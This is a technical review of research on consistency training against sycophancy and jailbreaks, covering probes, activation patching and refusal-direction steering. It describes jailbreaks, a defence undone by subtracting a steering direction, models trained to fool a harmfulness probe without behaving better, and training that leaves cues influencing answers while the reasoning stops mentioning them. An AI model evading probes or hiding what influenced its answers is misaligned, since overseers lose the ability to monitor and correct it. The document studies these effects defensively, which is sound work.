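Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a version of the two-by-two design to study fine-tuning that changes what a model asserts. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play people such as Charles Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. They tested whether the models represented claims as true if the character would have believed them, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether.

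For 30 personas, the researchers trained a new truth probe on each fine-tuned model and compared it with the original model's probe. At layer 30, the old and new probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, an angle of 14°. The new probes classified held-out true and false statements with about 96% accuracy. In the Darwin model, the old and new probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

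The experiment reports an average score, rather than an accuracy, for each of the four combinations of model and probe. Replacing the old model with the new one lowered the average score by 0.32, and replacing the old probe with the new one lowered it by 0.40. Because changing the probe affected the score about as much as changing the model, a change in raw score is hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores in their main comparisons so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

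Role-play training taught the models to speak as the characters without making them represent the characters' beliefs as true. It raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05 on this scale. The models also defended these false claims just 14% of the time when a user replied that many experts disagreed, compared with 65% for claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted.

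How much the truth direction rotates depends on the layer. After the same kind of role-play training, the old and new directions had an average cosine of 0.97 at layer 30 but 0.82, an angle of 35°, at layer 56. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly, gave a cosine of 0.58 at layer 56. Sturgeon and colleagues compare this with the role-play figure from layer 30, but the difference is smaller when both figures come from layer 56. A more intensive method of character training rotated the direction furthest, to a cosine of 0.40, but moved false beliefs towards the truth less than emergent misalignment did. The angle therefore doesn't track how much a model's represented beliefs changed.

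The intensive character training also shows why reusing an old scale is difficult. The researchers measured how much further the characters' beliefs had moved toward "true" than comparable falsehoods the characters would have rejected. The gap was 0.20 with new probes but only 0.04 with the old probe and its old scale. When they kept the old direction but reset 0 and 1 using the new model's own true and false statements, the gap rose to 0.39. They conclude that the low figure was mostly due to calibration. But resetting the scale divides by the distance between true and false statements, so a tenfold rise suggests that this distance had shrunk greatly along the old direction. Some of the model's general representation of truth had probably moved to other directions.

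### Answers can change while probes stay accurate

Laubrock provides the most detailed evidence on readout, comparing six base models with versions further trained by their developers as assistants. One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d′ for probes and for the models' own answers in two cases. The highest measurable d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe before | Probe after | Answers before | Answers after |
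|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

In both base models, a linear probe at the last prompt position separated true statements from false ones perfectly. OLMo 2's answers barely reflected this information, and Apertus's answers tended to rank true statements below false ones. Post-training largely or completely corrected the answers, and the probes stayed perfect. On its own, this result looks as if post-training changed only how the models use the information to answer.

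Further tests show that the representation changed too. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements without "not" and applied them to the negated ones. In the base models, these probes tended to score false statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, apparently because they detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way gave d′ values of +0.69 and +3.05. The earlier probes could not show this improvement because their scores were already at the maximum.

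Patching confirmed the change in OLMo 2. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though the base model's upper layers produced the answer. In Apertus, the same kind of patch transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement. Probes can therefore be perfect before and after training whether fine-tuning changes the encoding, the readout or both.

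In a controlled experiment, Laubrock also fine-tuned several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. For some copies, the training data also included about 2,000 examples of judging whether a human or an AI wrote a news article. The labels on these examples were correct for some copies and random for others. In the table, "transfer loss" is the drop in d′ when a probe trained on the base model is applied to the fine-tuned one, or the reverse, averaged over both directions. It is measured at the last prompt position in the upper third of the layers.

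| Measure (d′) | Conversations only | With random labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on newspaper texts | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Answers on short chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| Transfer loss on newspaper texts | 0.22 | 0.86 | 2.09 |

Fine-tuning on the correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper texts. Probes trained on each of these fine-tuned models were about as good as those trained on the base model, and probes reading the text itself transferred with almost no loss. At the last position, however, probes trained before fine-tuning did not work well on the fine-tuned models, and vice versa. This matches the "moved to a new direction" row in the invented table.

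But training on random labels also caused a substantial transfer loss, without improving the answers. Training on a question can therefore rearrange the activations where the answer forms, whether or not the model learns anything valid. A study of consistency training would need a similar control, such as a model trained on the same cued prompts with shuffled answers.

The short chats provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning made the models' answers depend on information the base model already represented, even where that information was misleading. A probe trained on the base model to identify AI-written news tended to rate chats written by people as more AI-like than chats written by AI, because features typical of AI-written news were more common in the human-written chats. The models trained with correct news labels made the same mistake. Their answers to individual chats had a rank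 correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 for the models trained with random labels. A word-based classifier trained on the same news articles was a weaker predictor of the correctly trained models' answers, with a correlation of 0.32.

### Training against a probe

If a probe's score becomes part of the training loss, the model can learn to score well on the probe without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers took two chat models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless responses. They then fine-tuned the models so that the probe would classify the activations on their own responses as harmless.

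When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's original boundary without a matching change in behaviour. Updating the probe after every training step worked much better, although the models seldom refused outright. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, saying that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. Many other responses were garbled.

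New linear probes could still detect harmfulness after this training. Their AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. A similar experiment on dishonesty gave AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. These probes used a fixed set of labelled responses, so the results show that the models still represented harmfulness or dishonesty in text they were given. The results are weaker evidence that a probe would detect either one when the models produced such text themselves.

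### Applying the design to BCT and ACT

None of these experiments used BCT or ACT. They still make it plausible that BCT changes readout, because supervised training on outputs changed answers in the role-play and authorship studies while probes could still read the relevant property. But as in the wrapper experiments, the training pressure was different. Role-play training doesn't penalise representing the truth, and training on correct authorship labels rewards the model for using what it represents, whereas BCT penalises the cue's effect on the answer. So the fact that truth or authorship information survived training doesn't imply that the cue's effect survives BCT.

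For ACT, the old probe provides little independent evidence. Let δ be the difference between the trained model's activation on the cued prompt and the original model's activation on the clean one. The old probe's scores for these two activations differ by

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖

ACT reduces the length of δ in the shared suffix. Once δ is small enough, the old clean-answer probe must give nearly the same reading with the cue as without it, so this agreement adds little information beyond the training loss. New probes are more informative, especially on cues that weren't in the training data or at response tokens that ACT didn't constrain. The size of the remaining effect also matters, because a new probe can detect a trace too small to change many answers.

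BCT's loss doesn't guarantee this, so all four combinations are informative. Researchers could also compare individual answers, as Laubrock does. They would train two probes on the original model, one for its clean answer and one for whether it will follow the cue, and test which better predicts the trained model's answers to cued prompts. If BCT trained later layers to rely on an answer that the model already represented, the clean-answer probe should predict the trained model's answers well, even on questions where the original model's clean answer was wrong. Researchers would then need steering or patching to test whether the trained model uses the direction that probe found.

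Like comparisons of activation shifts, comparisons of probes require the BCT and ACT models to resist the cue about equally well. If a probe detected the cue's full effect in a model that was still sycophantic, the simplest explanation would be that training hadn't worked.

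## Steering and patching the trained change

Probes don't show whether a model uses the information they find, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the answer changes. In work on consistency training, they have done this by patching and steering.

### The patching test behind ACT

In the patching test that led to ACT, Irpan and colleagues raised Gemma 2 2B's resistance to wrong suggestions from 49% to 86% by inserting clean activations at every layer, and to 65% by inserting them only at layer 20.

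A patch of this kind could hardly do better than 86%, because the model gets 39% of clean questions wrong. By the same rough correction for ordinary errors as before, it would avoid any particular wrong option only 87% of the time even without a suggestion. Patching every layer therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect.

Irpan and colleagues write in their text that they padded the shorter prompt on the left to align the two prompts, then patched all token positions. In their diagram's caption, however, they describe changing only the tokens that both prompts end with.

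The discrepancy affects how to interpret the layer 20 result. If they patched every position, all layers above 20 received clean activations, so the first response token should have been the same as on the clean prompt. Patching layer 20 should then have worked as well as patching every layer whenever the model answered immediately with a letter. Since it worked much less well, the cue must have regained its influence during longer responses, when the layers up to 20 could still attend to the unpatched opinion. If they patched only the shared ending, the layers above 20 could also attend directly to the opinion's tokens. In that case, the 65% result could mean that much of the cue's effect enters in those late layers.

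The patching test shows that clean activations are enough to restore clean answers, but not that training can produce those activations. After ACT, the same model avoided the suggestion 64% of the time, a gain about 41% as large as the one from patching every layer. If the patch covered all positions, the smaller gain is unsurprising, because ACT's loss ignores the cue's own tokens. If the patch covered only the shared ending, it showed the effect of reducing ACT's loss to zero, and training achieved much less.

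### Moving one activation out of a trained model

Gautam and colleagues patched activations from an ACT-trained Gemma 3 4B into the original model. They ran the trained model on a cued prompt, saved one residual-stream vector at the last prompt token, and inserted it into the original model's run on the same prompt. The original model's remaining layers then computed the answer. Patching this single vector at layer 26 of 34 recovered 78% of the accuracy gain from training. Vectors from about layers 22 to 32 worked best, while those from early layers made little difference.

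The result is evidence that training changed the encoding at layer 26. If the ACT model's vector had still favoured the suggested answer, the original model's later layers would probably have produced that answer, as they normally do. So for most of these prompts, training had either removed the cue's effect at the last position by layer 26 or outweighed it with a stronger signal for the correct answer.

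However, a vector this late in the model may simply carry the finished answer. Both models start from the same frozen token embeddings, so swapping the vector before the first layer changes nothing. They also share an output matrix, so swapping the vector after the last layer replaces the answer completely. Recovery must therefore rise from 0% to 100% somewhere in between, whatever training did. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched activation already reflects everything the layers below it computed, so it can restore a behaviour even if the important change happened in a much earlier layer.

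Two other patches would show what the ACT vector contains. The first would use a vector from the original model's run on the clean prompt. If it recovered as much as the ACT vector, recovery would require only the clean answer. The second would use a vector from an unrelated question with the same answer letter. If that also worked, the ACT vector would mostly encode the answer letter.

The choice of prompts also makes 78% hard to interpret. Gautam and colleagues measured recovery only on prompts where the original model gave the suggested answer and the trained model gave the correct one. The original model's accuracy on these prompts is 0% by construction, so this measure wouldn't detect whether the same patch made wrong any answers that the original model already got right. The figure also needs a baseline, because if the researchers counted a prompt as recovered whenever the correct answer's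 logit exceeded the suggested answer's, a patch that scrambled the two logits at random would recover about 50%.

Patches from the BCT model produced only marginal improvements. Gautam and colleagues take this as support for their view that BCT works differently from the activation-level methods. But as noted earlier, this BCT model may still have been sycophantic, in which case its activations couldn't be expected to restore the correct answer.

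### Testing encoding and readout together

Recovering 78% of the gain doesn't mean that changes elsewhere contribute only 22%. In the earlier two-number example, the original model's activation on the cued prompt was (0.2, 0.9), and its readout weights were (1, −1). Suppose training changes the activation to (0.9, 0.3) and the weights to (1, −0.4). A positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

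| Activation | Readout | Score | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | −0.70 | 0 |
| Trained | Original | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Original | Trained | −0.16 | 0.54 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.78 | 1.48 |

Patching the trained activation into the original model recovers 88% of the gain, and the new readout alone would supply 36%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the changes overlap. Once the activation carries less of the cue, it matters less that the new readout discounts the cue.

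Gautam and colleagues' patch corresponds to the second row of the table. The third row requires the reverse patch, from the original model into the trained one, which tests whether the trained model's later layers learned to resist the cue by themselves. If they did, the model will still answer correctly instead of following the suggestion. Researchers can also run both tests with low-rank adapters, by switching on only the adapters below a chosen layer or only those above it.

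Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem for pairs of components in a single model. Patching an upstream component makes the downstream one recompute its output, while patching the downstream component leaves the upstream one at its normal value. Neither experiment varies the two independently, so an interaction between them can go almost unnoticed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the kind of interaction they were looking for measured more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they patched both components at once.

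Interactions can still be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues examined a well-studied connection between attention heads in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. In the median run, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size. All four combinations in the table are worth measuring for consistency training, since fine-tuning can change many layers at once.

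### Blocking the residual stream

Gautam and colleagues also claim that the effect of consistency training passes through the residual stream. To test this, they took the average shift that each training method produced in the output of an attention or MLP block, added it at the same point in the original model, and recorded how the residual stream changed in later layers. They then repeated the run with the same vector added, but subtracted the recorded change at one of those layers. On 32 prompts, this removed essentially all of the steering effect for all four methods.

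This outcome is close to an arithmetic identity. If r_base is the residual stream without steering at the chosen layer and r_steered is the residual stream with it, the subtraction gives

r_steered − (r_steered − r_base) = r_base

Every later layer then receives exactly what it would have received without steering, so the answer has to return to what it was. The same would happen with a random vector, because a transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream. The experiment is therefore a good check of the code but reveals little about consistency training. Subtracting only part of the recorded change, such as its component along one direction, would be more informative because the original answer might or might not return.

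Gautam and colleagues compared how each method's shift affected the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the suggested answer's. At several sites, BCT's shift moved the margin in the opposite direction from the average shift of the activation-level methods. They interpret this to mean that the BCT model learned a different correction. But if the activation-level shift favours the correct answer, as it should, then BCT's shift at those sites favours the wrong answer the user suggested. This adds to the doubt about whether BCT had worked in this model. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism.

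### A direction that controls refusal

The most detailed causal evidence on jailbreaks comes from steering. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied ACT to five reasoning models. Each jailbreak completely reworded a harmful request, so it shared only about six tokens with the plain version, all from the chat template at the end of the prompt. ACT matched the two versions' activations at those tokens. A second loss term kept activations on ordinary requests close to the original model's.

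Shah and colleagues then calculated the average shift in activations from the original model to the trained one on the training jailbreaks, at those tokens only. They scaled this vector, d, to a length of 1 at each layer. On new prompts, they multiplied d by a number called the steering strength, then added the result to the original model's activations in later layers or subtracted it from the trained model's.

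The table shows how often Qwen3-8B refused.

| Steering strength | Original model plus d, jailbreaks | ACT model minus d, jailbreaks | Original model plus d, benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 95% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 95% | 1% |
| 5 | 61% | 58% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 21% |

Without steering, the original model refused about 1% of the jailbreaks and the ACT model about 96%. The two rates cross at a steering strength of about 5 and have almost exactly swapped by 10. Shah and colleagues detected refusals by looking for standard openings such as "I can't", and read a sample of the other responses to confirm that the model had complied.

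The direction worked less well in the other models. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, adding it again raised refusals and subtracting it lowered them, but at the strength where the original model refused 99% of jailbreaks, the model also refused 56% of benign requests. Shah and colleagues call the results for the remaining three models partial. In Gemma 4 E4B, for example, adding the direction raised refusals from 7% to 34%, but subtracting it left the trained model refusing 98% of jailbreaks. Stronger steering made that model's output break down. Shah and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found the right settings for each model. A single direction may also fail to capture the change that training made in these models.

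Shah and colleagues also scaled d to a length of 1, so a strength of 10 could be larger or smaller than the shift ACT produced. They added d in several layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total change can be much larger than the stated strength. If it exceeded the trained shift, subtracting d may have overpowered the defence instead of reversing it. Adding the average shift in one layer, without rescaling it, would be a fairer test of how much of ACT's effect it explains.

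### A compact shift or ordinary refusal?

If subtracting one direction makes the trained model comply again, the computation that leads to compliance must still be there. ACT seems to have added a shallow wrapper, a compact shift that leaves most of the original model intact.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned a model to detect when it had been steered. The paper compared how an injected vector's effects spread through the layers with the fine-tuned adapter on and off. A linear map described the spread about equally well in both cases, so the pathway wasn't new. But the two maps predicted effects in different directions, and only those predicted for the fine-tuned model triggered detection. The paper concluded that fine-tuning had redirected an existing pathway towards a new output. ACT could similarly redirect existing computation towards refusal.

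But a single direction also controls refusal in models that never had consistency training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in ordinary chat models by taking a difference between average activations. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Finding a refusal direction in an ACT model may therefore reveal more about how language models represent refusal than about ACT.

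ACT's loss makes this explanation particularly plausible. If ACT met its target perfectly, its shift would exactly reverse the jailbreak's effect on the original model, so researchers could compute d from the original model alone. Because d would be the average difference between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers, it would probably control refusal even without ACT. *Genesis Steering* (2026) describes a related method that estimates a steering direction from a model's fine-tuning examples.

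The results on benign requests support the idea that ACT draws on information the model already had. At a steering strength of 5, the original model refused 61% of jailbreaks but no benign requests. Both received the same steering, so the difference must come from how the original model represented the two kinds of prompt. It was apparently closer to refusing the jailbreaks, even though it complied with nearly all of them without steering. The benign requests may be easy to distinguish from jailbreaks if they were ordinary instructions, so safe requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

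This is consistent with other research on refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They extracted the harmfulness direction at a token in the instruction and the refusal direction at a token after it. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. ACT trains on tokens after the instruction, so it could restore the refusal signal there without changing how the model represents harmfulness.

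Even so, steering can't establish that ACT uses the original refusal direction, because different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A better test would remove from d the part it shares with the original refusal direction and steer with what is left. If the remainder had no effect, ACT would probably have changed when the model refuses more than it changed how the model refuses.

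Averaging may also hide how ACT handles individual jailbreaks. Training might shift every jailbreak's activations by the same vector, which would leave the differences between a role-play framing and a fictional one in place. Or it might shift each by a different vector that cancels that framing's particular effect. Only the second removes the cue from the encoding. If Δ is the shift on one jailbreak at a given layer and token, the ratio

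‖average Δ‖² / average ‖Δ‖²

would help to tell these apart. It equals 1 if every jailbreak shifts by the same vector and falls towards 0 as the shifts become more varied. This calculation needs only the activations that Shah and colleagues already used to compute d.

Some of the steering effect may also come from what the model writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in reasoning models depends on the written chain of thought as well as on activations.

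The two explanations are compatible, because ACT could make a small change that activates an existing refusal mechanism. The steering results fit this account well, at least for Qwen3-8B, but they don't show where in the model the change begins. A few early attention heads might stop attending to the jailbreak's framing, or later layers might restore the refusal signal after the framing has suppressed it. Either could produce the same average shift at the end of the prompt.

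### Steering after two other treatments for sycophancy

In a small experiment on Qwen3-8B, models with similar scores responded very differently to steering. The experimenters used ordinary fine-tuning on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, and the model learned to praise the answer. When users were wrong, the fine-tuned model agreed with them 52% of the time. The experimenters then tested two ways of reducing this agreement with wrong answers, neither of which is consistency training.

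The first was inoculation prompting, which Anthropic describes as changing the training prompts to ask explicitly for the undesired behaviour, so that the model learns less of it as a general habit. In this experiment, the added instruction told the model to praise and agree with the user whether or not the answer was correct. The training responses stayed the same, and the experimenters removed the instruction for testing.

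The second method, counterfactual reflection training, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experimenters started from the sycophantic model, interrupted conversations to ask what mattered in that situation, and trained the model only on its answers, never on corrected replies to the user.

| Measure | After inoculation prompting | After reflection training |
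|---|---|---|
| Agrees with wrong users | 5% | 2% |
| Disputes correct users | 15% | 54% |
| Agrees with wrong users when steered towards sycophancy | 46% | 4% |

The steering row shows results from the strongest setting at layer 18, on 100 new prompts where both models started at 0%. The same steering left the untrained model near 1%. Steering at layers 14 and 16 had a much smaller effect on the inoculated model. The experimenters compare inoculation to a gate that steering can reopen, and reflection training to a broader rewrite.

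The difference between the two treated models may partly reflect how strongly each leans towards disagreement. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong user are −4 in one model and −8 in the other. Both would agree less than 2% of the time, and a test on 100 prompts could show 0% for each. An intervention that adds 4 to the log-odds would raise the first to 50% but the second to only 2%, even if both models had the same sycophantic computation. The reflection-trained model disputed more than half of correct answers, so it probably did lean further towards disagreement.

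Comparing the inoculated model with the untrained one avoids most of this problem, since the two disputed correct users about equally often. The inoculated model responded much more to steering, which suggests that it retained some effect of its training on agreeable replies. This is plausible because inoculation trains the model to agree when an instruction asks for it. With the system prompt "Always agree with the user", the inoculated model agreed with wrong users 97% of the time, compared with 37% for the reflection-trained model.

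A model can also have a low rate of agreement without correcting mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that placing the instruction after the user's message reduced sycophantic agreement by 21 percentage points on average, but genuine corrections stayed below 0.6% in every condition. The experiment on common divisors excluded responses without a clear verdict from its rates, so evasive answers wouldn't have counted either way.

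Patching gave a much weaker result than steering. When the experimenters copied the sycophantic model's residual-stream activations into the inoculated model at three middle layers, agreement with wrong users rose only from 0% to 5%. Agreement rose to 3% in the reflection-trained model, and it also rose in the untrained model. They concluded that patching hadn't revealed a clear state that could be transferred between models. The experiment covered only one model, one training seed and one artificial task.

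Patching and steering may give different results because their interventions differ in size. Patching inserts activations that the sycophantic model produced, whereas a strong steering vector can push activations further than any normal prompt would. The same caution applies to ACT's refusal direction. Copying the original model's activations on a jailbreak into the ACT model, at the shared tokens only, would test the defence with changes of a natural size. If the ACT model still refused, training must also have changed how it processes the prompt's other tokens or its own response.

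## Testing trained models on new cues and for unacknowledged influence

A trained model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts gives indirect evidence about what changed inside it. Suppose a model trained to ignore "I think it's B" also ignores a black square beside option B. A correction tied to the words "I think" couldn't explain this, so training must have changed something that affects the model's response to both cues. If the model still follows the square, the correction is probably narrower.

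Testing a correction on new cues shows how broadly it works but not where it is in the network, so we still need patching to distinguish changes in encoding from changes in readout. It is easier to test whether a model has stopped mentioning a cue that still influences it, because transcripts show both the answer and whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

### One training cue and six test cues

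Imran and colleagues looked for suppressed mention in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, and GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. They trained both on one kind of cue, a short argument for a wrong option. The prompt presented the argument as someone else's and included an instruction to answer truthfully without being biased by it. The training questions came from LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

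The test questions came from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The researchers added the training cue and five new ones: a user's stated preference for a wrong option, a "fun fact" about a wrong option, a wrong answer planted in the model's own previous turn, the black squares, and a series of worked examples with wrong answers.

They generated one response to the cued prompt and one to the clean prompt for each question x. Let b(x) be 1 if the cued response chooses the suggested option and 0 otherwise, and let u(x) be the same for the clean response. Over n questions, the switch rate towards the cue is

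(1/n) Σ max(0, b(x) − u(x))

This is the share of questions on which the model chose the suggested option only when the cue was present. The mention rate is the share of those switched answers whose response contains any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue. This standard is generous. A response that criticises the argument and then picks the suggested option still counts, so a mention isn't necessarily an admission that the cue mattered.

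### Matching rates instead of responses

Imran and colleagues compared BCT with their own method, rate matching consistency training, which applies reinforcement learning to the chosen answer only.

The model generates 128 responses to each version of a question. Let p_cued and p_clean be the shares that choose the suggested option, and let Tᵢ be 1 if response i to the cued prompt chooses it and 0 otherwise. The reward for that response is

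rᵢ = −(p_cued − p_clean)(Tᵢ − p_cued)

In their earlier example, the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A cued response that picks the option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other cued response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Training therefore makes the model less likely to pick the option when the cue is present, and the rewards shrink toward zero as the gap closes. If the model picked the option less often with the cue than without it, the signs would reverse, so the method doesn't teach the model to avoid whatever the cue suggests.

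Discussing the cue does not itself change a response's reward. Training could still make mentions rarer if most responses that discuss the cue also follow it, because penalising responses that follow the cue would then penalise most of those that discuss it. Imran and colleagues cite Drori and colleagues (2025), who found that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning look safer.

Rate matching needed far fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It used 64 questions, and the model generated 16,384 responses to them. BCT used 2,048 questions mixed with as many ordinary instructions, and in preliminary tests it needed at least 2,000 questions to have a significant effect. The researchers trained with three learning rates for each method and pooled the results.

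### Fewer mentions of cues that still work

The table summarises the changes relative to the untrained models. "New cues" is the average over the five cues that weren't in the training data.

| Measure | Model | After BCT | After rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches towards the training cue | Both | Fell the most | Fell |
| Switches towards new cues | Llama | Fell | Fell about as much |
| Switches towards new cues | GPT-OSS | No significant change | Fell |
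| Mentions of the training cue | Llama | Fell | No significant fall |
| Mentions of the training cue | GPT-OSS | Fell | Fell |
| Mentions of new cues | Llama | Fell | No significant fall |
| Mentions of new cues | GPT-OSS | Fell | Rose |

In Llama, BCT's effect extended beyond the wording of the training cue, so the model had learned more than how to recognise someone else's argument. In GPT-OSS, the model followed a wrong answer planted in its own previous turn significantly more often after BCT than before, a failure that isn't visible in the average for new cues. This was the only cue that involved more than one turn. A correction limited to the training cue would have left this cue's effect unchanged, so BCT must have changed something more general, and some of that change was harmful.

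BCT reduced mentions of the cue even among answers that had switched towards it, including for cues not used in training. Imran and colleagues interpret this as obfuscation. Rate matching largely avoided this, except on the training cue in GPT-OSS. With two training cues instead of one, BCT again reduced mentions substantially, while rate matching reduced them much less.

BCT's effect on switching was smaller than in the original study by Chua and colleagues. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because their test questions were much harder than their training questions, but they didn't test that explanation.

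### Could chance explain the fall in mentions?

A model can switch to the answer a cue suggests by chance, because models sample their answers and may pick B in one response and C in another. If training removes the switches that the cue causes and leaves the accidental ones, the responses that still switch will mention the cue less often, even if the model conceals nothing.

The numbers below are invented. They show how large this effect could be if the model mentions the cue in 90% of the switches that the cue causes and in none of the accidental ones.

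| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switch because of the cue | 20% | 5% |
| Answers that switch by chance | 5% | 5% |
| Share of switches that the cue caused | 80% | 50% |
| Mention rate among switches | 72% | 45% |

The mention rate falls by 27 percentage points, although the model is exactly as open about the cue's influence as before.

Chance is a serious concern with these test questions because the untrained models were often guessing. They answered only 11% to 13% of the clean questions correctly. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rates mix the cue's influence with random variation. Two of their other measurements are relevant to how much this matters.

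The first is a control model, trained on clean prompts with its own clean responses. It mentioned cues about as often as the untrained model, so fine-tuning in general doesn't cause the fall in mentions. But the control also kept following the cues, so it doesn't rule out that accidental switches diluted the cue-caused ones. In the invented example, a control like this would stay at 80% cue-caused switches and a 72% mention rate.

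The second measurement is the rate of switches away from the suggested option, which is more useful here. Suppose the model picks this option with probability u on the clean prompt and b on the cued prompt. With independent samples, the two kinds of switch have probabilities

towards = b(1 − u) and away = u(1 − b)

If the cue has no influence, b equals u and the two rates are the same. The rate of switches away from the cue is therefore a rough estimate of how often the model switches towards it by chance. When the cue is effective, b is larger than u, so the estimate is somewhat low.

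If all questions in the invented example were alike, the rate of switches away would be about 4% before training and 5% after, when it would be nearly half the 10% rate of switches towards the cue. Imran and colleagues report that switches away were rare compared with switches towards the cue for both models, which suggests that chance accounts for a minority of switches overall. The ratio of switches away to switches towards the cue matters most for BCT on the training cue, where cue-caused switches fell furthest, but Imran and colleagues didn't use it to correct the mention rates.

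Such a correction would be simple. Dividing the mention rate by

1 − away/towards

gives about 85% both before and after training in the invented example, so the apparent fall disappears. With real questions the correction would be approximate, because some are much easier to guess on than others.

Two results are hard to explain by dilution alone. On new cues, BCT and rate matching reduced Llama's switches by similar amounts, so dilution should have lowered mentions about equally, but only BCT lowered them significantly. In GPT-OSS, BCT left the average switch rate on new cues about the same, yet mentions fell. Dilution could produce this only if accidental switches had replaced many of the cue-caused ones, in which case switches away from the cue should also have become common.

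BCT therefore probably did make models less likely to mention cues that influenced them, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, especially for the training cue. Dilution might also explain why rate matching reduced GPT-OSS's mentions of that cue.

Alternatively, BCT may have removed some kinds of influence more thoroughly than others. Suppose half of the untrained model's cue-caused switches come from openly deferring to the argument, and half from a slight bias that never appears in the reasoning. If training eliminated only the open deference, the mention rate would fall to zero even though no response had become less candid. The remaining influence would be just as hard for someone monitoring the model to see as if training had suppressed mentions of the cue. But the internal change would be different, because training would have removed one route of influence and left another in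 place.

Repeated sampling could separate these explanations. Researchers could generate 50 clean responses per question and keep only the questions where neither the original nor the trained model ever chose the suggested option. If either model then chose that option when cued, the cue would almost always be the reason. If the original model followed the cue and mentioned it on some of these questions, and the trained model still followed it there but no longer mentioned it, that would be good evidence of suppressed mention.

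The number of unacknowledged switches also matters. In the invented example, 25% of answers switched before training and 28% of those didn't mention the cue, so 7% of all answers were unacknowledged switches. After training, 10% switched and 55% of those didn't mention the cue, which is 5.5% of all answers. Total hidden influence can therefore fall even when the mention rate falls. The result for GPT-OSS on new cues is more worrying, because the switch rate didn't fall.

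### New wordings, people and positions

Gautam and colleagues tested more directly whether BCT depends on exact wording. They began with models fine-tuned on harmful advice using inoculation prompting, which added an instruction describing the bad behaviour to every training example. This instruction became a trigger. The models behaved well without it, but when it was included again, 29% to 40% of their responses to unrelated questions were misaligned in the main experiment.

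The researchers then treated the trigger as the cue and used BCT to train the models to respond as they did without it. Training on at most 200 pairs per model reduced misalignment under the trigger to nearly zero, while an equal amount of training on ordinary instructions reduced it only partly.

The effect of BCT extended beyond the exact wording of the trigger. Models trained on bad advice about extreme sports, medicine or finance gave misaligned responses at most 4% of the time to paraphrases of the trigger and to indirect prompts that only implied a harmful persona. The main exception was a generic instruction to be malicious and evil, which still noticeably affected the medical and financial models.

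That exception could simply be the models following an explicit instruction, rather than a sign that part of the trigger survived. In a discussion of the experiment, Gautam and Shah report that the same instruction made the original models, before any harmful training, misaligned 60% of the time on average. After inoculation and consistency training, the figure was roughly 11% to 17%.

The results of a test with different personas look even stronger at first. Gautam and colleagues placed biographical facts in the prompt, such as a birthplace and a favourite food, which together pointed to a historical or fictional person. Before BCT, the model given 32 facts adopted the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler only, it adopted none of 44 identities. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well.

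However, the test used four questions, including "What is your name?", that were all among the 19 used in training. BCT trains the model to give its clean answers to these questions, so the model could have learned the answers themselves. The test shows that the defence works for new people, but doesn't show whether it does for new questions.

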